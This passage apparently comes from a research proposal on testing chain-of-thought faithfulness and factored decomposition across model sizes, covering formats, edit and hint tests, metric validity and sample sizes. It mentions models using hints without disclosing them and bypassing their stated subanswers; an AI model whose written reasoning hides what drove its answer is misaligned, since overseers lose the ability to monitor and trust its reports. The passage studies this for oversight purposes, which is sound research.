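If both curves rise, each view is partly right, and the answer depends on how much accuracy an overseer would give up for a given gain in faithfulness. The gain can also grow while decomposition itself becomes less faithful. For example, if mistakes change 40% of CoT answers and 60% of decomposed answers on a small model, but 10% and 40% on a large one, the gain rises from 20 to 30 points. The study should therefore report each format's faithfulness as well as the difference.

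Researchers should also commit to their predictions before they see any results. Bu and colleagues did this with a rule for predicting which call in a pipeline would lose accuracy. Their rule differed from a simpler one on four predictions. The simpler rule did better on three, and the fourth was void. If they hadn't committed in advance, they could easily have adjusted their rule to fit the results.

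### Models and questions

The design described here is a proposal, based on the methods and problems of existing experiments.

Researchers would start with one family of models at several sizes. Qwen3 is a good candidate because Xin has already run five sizes of it and users can switch its thinking mode off. They would run each size as a base model and as a post-trained model with thinking on and off. This comparison wouldn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning training, since post-training changes other things too. A cleaner but more expensive test would apply reinforcement learning on reasoning to only some copies of one base model.

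Every size should run at the same numerical precision. Xin compressed the larger models to fit them on a small graphics processor (GPU). As a check, Xin compressed the 4B model the same way, and the share of runs in which it followed an edited step fell from 91% to 87%.

The model family should extend well beyond 14B parameters. Madhwal and colleagues found that models up to about 70B often became much more accurate with decomposition, while frontier models gained little or got worse. A study of small models might cover only the sizes at which decomposition helps.

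Each model would answer every question directly, perhaps 16 times, and the researchers would group the questions by how often that model got them right. Within a group, accuracy limits measured reliance by about the same amount at every model size. The researchers should group the questions using one batch of answers and take their measurements from another, because lucky guesses in the first batch make some questions look easier than they are. They should also report results on the same questions for every model, since each group will contain different questions for different models.

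Some of the questions should be too hard for the model even with written reasoning. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), monitorability fell as logic puzzles got larger. The paper suggests that a model may use a hint without clearly writing out its reasoning when a puzzle is too hard for it. So harder tasks don't always make the reasoning more informative, and a study with only two levels of difficulty could easily get the trend wrong.

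### Formats and token budgets

Bu and colleagues point out that the 2023 comparison changed both the number of calls to the model and the context given to each call. Five formats would separate the effects of these two changes.

| Format | Where the model answers subquestions | Which stages see the original question |
|---|---|---|
| CoT | No subquestions | All |
| CoT decomposition | Same context | All |
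| Separate calls with the question | Separate contexts | All |
| Factored decomposition | Separate contexts | Decomposing and recomposing |
| Factored decomposition with a hidden question | Separate contexts | Decomposing only |

Each format differs from the one above it in one main respect. Comparing the last two shows how much the model bypasses its subanswers when it can see the question at recomposition. When the question is hidden, the model needs a rule for combining the subanswers, and it would write that rule while decomposing. The instruction to defer to earlier steps should appear in every format or in none, because in 2023 only factored decomposition had it.

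Factored decomposition also uses more tokens, because each call repeats some instructions. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) shows one way to compare methods fairly when their token use differs. It measures the average number of tokens a method uses and compares its accuracy with that of repeated sampling using the same number of tokens. Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which a model reviews and revises its own work, were less accurate than repeated sampling on models from 1.5B to 7B.

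Decomposition might also lose more accuracy relative to a vote among several chains of thought than relative to a single chain. But a vote leaves the overseer with several chains, none of which explains the result by itself. The researchers should therefore report the accuracy loss against both baselines and measure the faithfulness gain against a single chain.

Too low a token limit would also distort the results. In Bu and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20B reached the limit on 16 of 200 mathematics problems when it tried to solve each one in a single call. If the limit cuts off ordinary reasoning, decomposition will seem to reduce accuracy less than it really does.

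### Do the tests detect unfaithful reasoning?

Before using a test to compare model sizes, researchers should check that it works on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created such cases by changing what a model believes. A model that believes Rihanna is a researcher should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, and so should a model that believes she is a lawyer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only for the first model. A test passes if it gives the faithful explanation the higher score, so a test that scored at random would pass half the time.

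Seven tests were checked on a 7B Qwen2.5 model and a 9B Gemma 2 model, and none beat chance on every task with both models. The table shows the pass rates, in percent, for the two kinds of reliance test from the 2023 decomposition experiment.

| Task | Truncation, Qwen | Truncation, Gemma | Inserted mistake, Qwen | Inserted mistake, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 75.2 | 41.6 | 49.3 | 40.5 |
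| Analogies | 50.1 | 30.0 | 58.0 | 59.9 |
| Counting objects | 46.8 | 28.6 | 57.9 | 41.7 |
| Multi-step questions | 49.0 | 46.5 | 44.0 | 55.0 |

None of the seven tests did significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, which came from StrategyQA, one of the four question sets used in 2023. This weakens the claim that high reliance scores show faithful reasoning.

It doesn't refute that claim, though. Most of the explanations were short, prewritten statements, and cutting one off can leave a meaningless fragment. The changes to the models' beliefs also didn't always work. On the analogies, the models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the other one more than half the time. On fact-checking, however, the changes worked almost every time, and both reliance tests still scored below 50% with Gemma.

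Zaman and Srivastava also ran four of the tests on Qwen2.5 models with 7B, 32B and 72B parameters and found no consistent trend. At 32B, for example, the mistake test worked worst on analogies and counting but best on fact-checking, compared with the other two sizes. A study of model size could therefore find a dip or a peak that comes entirely from the test. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the check at every size.

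The measurements should include how much an edit changes the probability of the answer, not only whether the answer changes. On fact-checking with Qwen, measuring the change in probability raised the pass rate of the truncation test from 3.0% to 75.2%. Much of that increase probably comes from having fewer ties. When only answer changes are recorded and neither explanation's answer changes, both explanations get the same score, which the test counts as a failure.

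*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared faithfulness tests with human judgments. Each test's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen unfaithful chain as less faithful than a randomly chosen faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. A test that removes one step at a time scored 0.349, so it usually got the order wrong. Treating every wrong answer as unfaithful scored 0.696, and a language model that read the chains scored 0.782.

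A model that has really solved a problem may be able to recover its answer when a step is missing, whereas an answer that depends on an invented justification may change more easily. If so, better models would tend to look less faithful on tests that remove steps, because they recover more easily. That would be another reason to doubt that falling scores show reasoning is becoming less faithful.

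The human judgments aren't a reliable standard either. They come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which had annotators read the question, chain and answer, then judge whether the chain reflected the model's internal reasoning. The annotators couldn't observe that reasoning, so their labels may partly measure plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. About 69% of the chains that annotators called unfaithful also had wrong answers, so the errors may have influenced their judgments.

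Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a second set of chains that didn't depend on annotators. Some were chains in which the model changed its answer after a hint without mentioning it. But they acknowledge that the comparison chains came from problems the model had solved without help, where removing a step should matter less anyway. The model also solved 59% of the hinted problems when it tried them again without the hint, so something other than the hint may have caused many of the changes.

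The proposed study would use truncation only for comparison with the 2023 results. Its main test of whether a model relies on its reasoning would be to edit that reasoning in a way whose correct effect on the answer is known in advance. It would report results for right and wrong answers separately, because better models give fewer wrong answers, and that alone could change an overall score.

The study would also need a hint test. Researchers would sample each question several times under each of four conditions: no hint, a hint only during decomposition, a hint only during recomposition, and a hint at both stages. Half the hints should be correct, so that a format can't score well just because the model ignores users' hints.

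The researchers would also have to choose in advance how to judge disclosure. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that when automated judges disagree, they are often measuring different things rather than simply making errors. It finds less room for disagreement with hints about how an answer will be graded, because models tend either to embrace these hints fully or to ignore them. Such hints would therefore be a good choice for the main comparison across sizes.

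### Editing a subanswer in the box task

Xin's box-swap task can provide the edit test because every correct state is known. The simplest split, in which each subquestion continues from the previous state, would make the last subanswer the final answer, so the model could copy it without combining anything.

A better way is to divide the swaps into blocks that the model can work out separately. For example, the boxes might start as ABCD and go through four swaps: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 4. Each subquestion uses the placeholder letters WXYZ for the starting contents.

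| | Correct subanswers | First subanswer edited |
|---|---|---|
| WXYZ after swapping 1 and 2, then 2 and 3 | XYWZ | **ZWXY** |
| WXYZ after swapping 1 and 4, then 3 and 4 | ZXWY | ZXWY |
| ABCD rearranged by the first subanswer | BCAD | DABC |
| That result rearranged by the second subanswer | DCBA | CADB |

At recomposition, the model gets the two subanswers and has to do the last two rows itself. If it answers CADB, it used the edited subanswer. If it answers DCBA, it probably ignored that subanswer and redid the swaps from the original question. Any other answer is a mistake in combining the subanswers.

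The researchers would run this test in two versions, one with the original question visible at recomposition and one with only the starting letters, the subanswers and the rule for combining them. The second version leaves out the list of swaps, so the model can't work out DCBA except by luck. If DCBA is common only when the question is visible, the model is bypassing its subanswers.

They would also need to separate reliance from the ability to combine subanswers, which Xin's test doesn't fully do. One way is to measure

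reliance = share that follow the edit / accuracy with correct subanswers and a hidden question.

Both conditions require the same calculation. If a model combines correct subanswers successfully 80% of the time and follows the edit 60% of the time, its reliance is 60/80, or 75%. The researchers would write the subanswers in both conditions, so mistakes in answering subquestions wouldn't affect the result. For CoT and CoT decomposition, the equivalent edit would replace BCAD with DABC after the second swap.

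The number of swaps sets the difficulty, so researchers would vary it to get problems that each model solves directly about 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The easiest problems are the best test of bypassing. If the largest models still follow edits on problems they can solve directly 90% of the time, greater capability alone doesn't make them bypass their subanswers. If they mostly give the true answer despite the edits, recomposition has the predicted problem.

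### How many questions would it take?

The accuracy cost is small, so detecting a change in it takes many questions. Let p be the accuracy of CoT, q the accuracy of decomposition and δ the change in cost between two model sizes. If every format and size uses different questions, the number needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / δ².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change (80% power). With the 2023 accuracies of 86.0% and 81.8%, detecting a 2-point change takes

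n = 7.84 × 2 × (0.120 + 0.149) / 0.0004 ≈ 10,600.

Giving every format the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing results question by question, since some questions are easier than others for every model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the variance of the difference between two models on the same question is usually close to p(1 − p), about half of what independent questions would give. If this also holds for two formats on one model, the study needs about 5,300 questions.

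Averaging several answers to each question reduces the number further. Wang found that, on the MATH-500 benchmark, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling answers. At that ratio, averaging four answers leaves at most 40% of the variance.

| Design | Questions needed for a 2-point change | Smallest change detectable with 1,200 questions (points) |
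|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each format and size | 10,600 | 5.9 |
| Same questions for both formats | 5,300 | 4.2 |
| Same questions, four answers to each | 2,100 | 2.7 |

The 2023 experiment used 1,200 questions. Repeating it on a second model with one answer to each question could detect a change in the accuracy lost to decomposition only if that loss roughly doubled or disappeared, even if the models were compared question by question. Generating four answers to each of 2,100 questions takes more computation than generating one answer to each of 5,300, but many benchmarks have fewer than 5,300 questions. HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, has only 164 problems.

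Changes in the faithfulness gain are easier to detect than changes in the accuracy loss because the gain is much larger. With the 2023 rates of 33.6% and 9.6% on the mistake test, about 1,900 independent questions would be enough to detect a 5-point change in the gain, and even 1,200 would be enough to detect whether the 24-point gain had halved. A modest study could therefore settle whether the gain persists in larger models well before anyone knows how the accuracy loss changes.

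Several edits to the same piece of reasoning don't count as independent questions. Miller shows how to correct standard errors for related items. On one reading benchmark, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

The accuracy measurements alone need about 400,000 final answers (five sizes × five formats × three training settings × 5,300 questions), and many of these take several calls. Xin produced 180,000 short outputs on a single GPU, so this is feasible for small models, but large models with thinking switched on would need far more compute.

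### What such a study couldn't answer

The box task gives exact results because each edit has one correct consequence. On a natural question, such as whether an apology was sincere, people may disagree about whether a changed subanswer should change the conclusion. A model that follows an edit may still have done other reasoning internally, as Xin acknowledges. In the proposed version, the researchers would choose the subquestions, so the edit test couldn't show whether a model words its own subquestions to favour an answer.

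Long tasks with tool use are even harder to test. If someone edits an intermediate result, the model may run the command again and discover the error. The test would count that as ignoring the written result, although an overseer would want the model to check it. These tasks are also expensive to repeat, so thousands of paired trials may not be practical.

The usefulness of decomposition could change with model size quite differently in models trained to decompose. *DecomposeRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 3B and 7B models to ask useful subquestions when checking claims. The 7B model had a bigger advantage on unfamiliar kinds of claims, but limited computing resources ruled out training 14B or 32B versions.

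Training for accuracy may also weaken a model's dependence on its subanswers, which overseers want. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that received subquestions throughout training came to rely on them too much and stopped improving. The paper's solution was to provide subquestions only when a problem was hard enough. The subquestions had no answers, so the result may not carry over to subanswers. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model to decompose questions, reward only one for following its subanswers, and compare both on the same tests.
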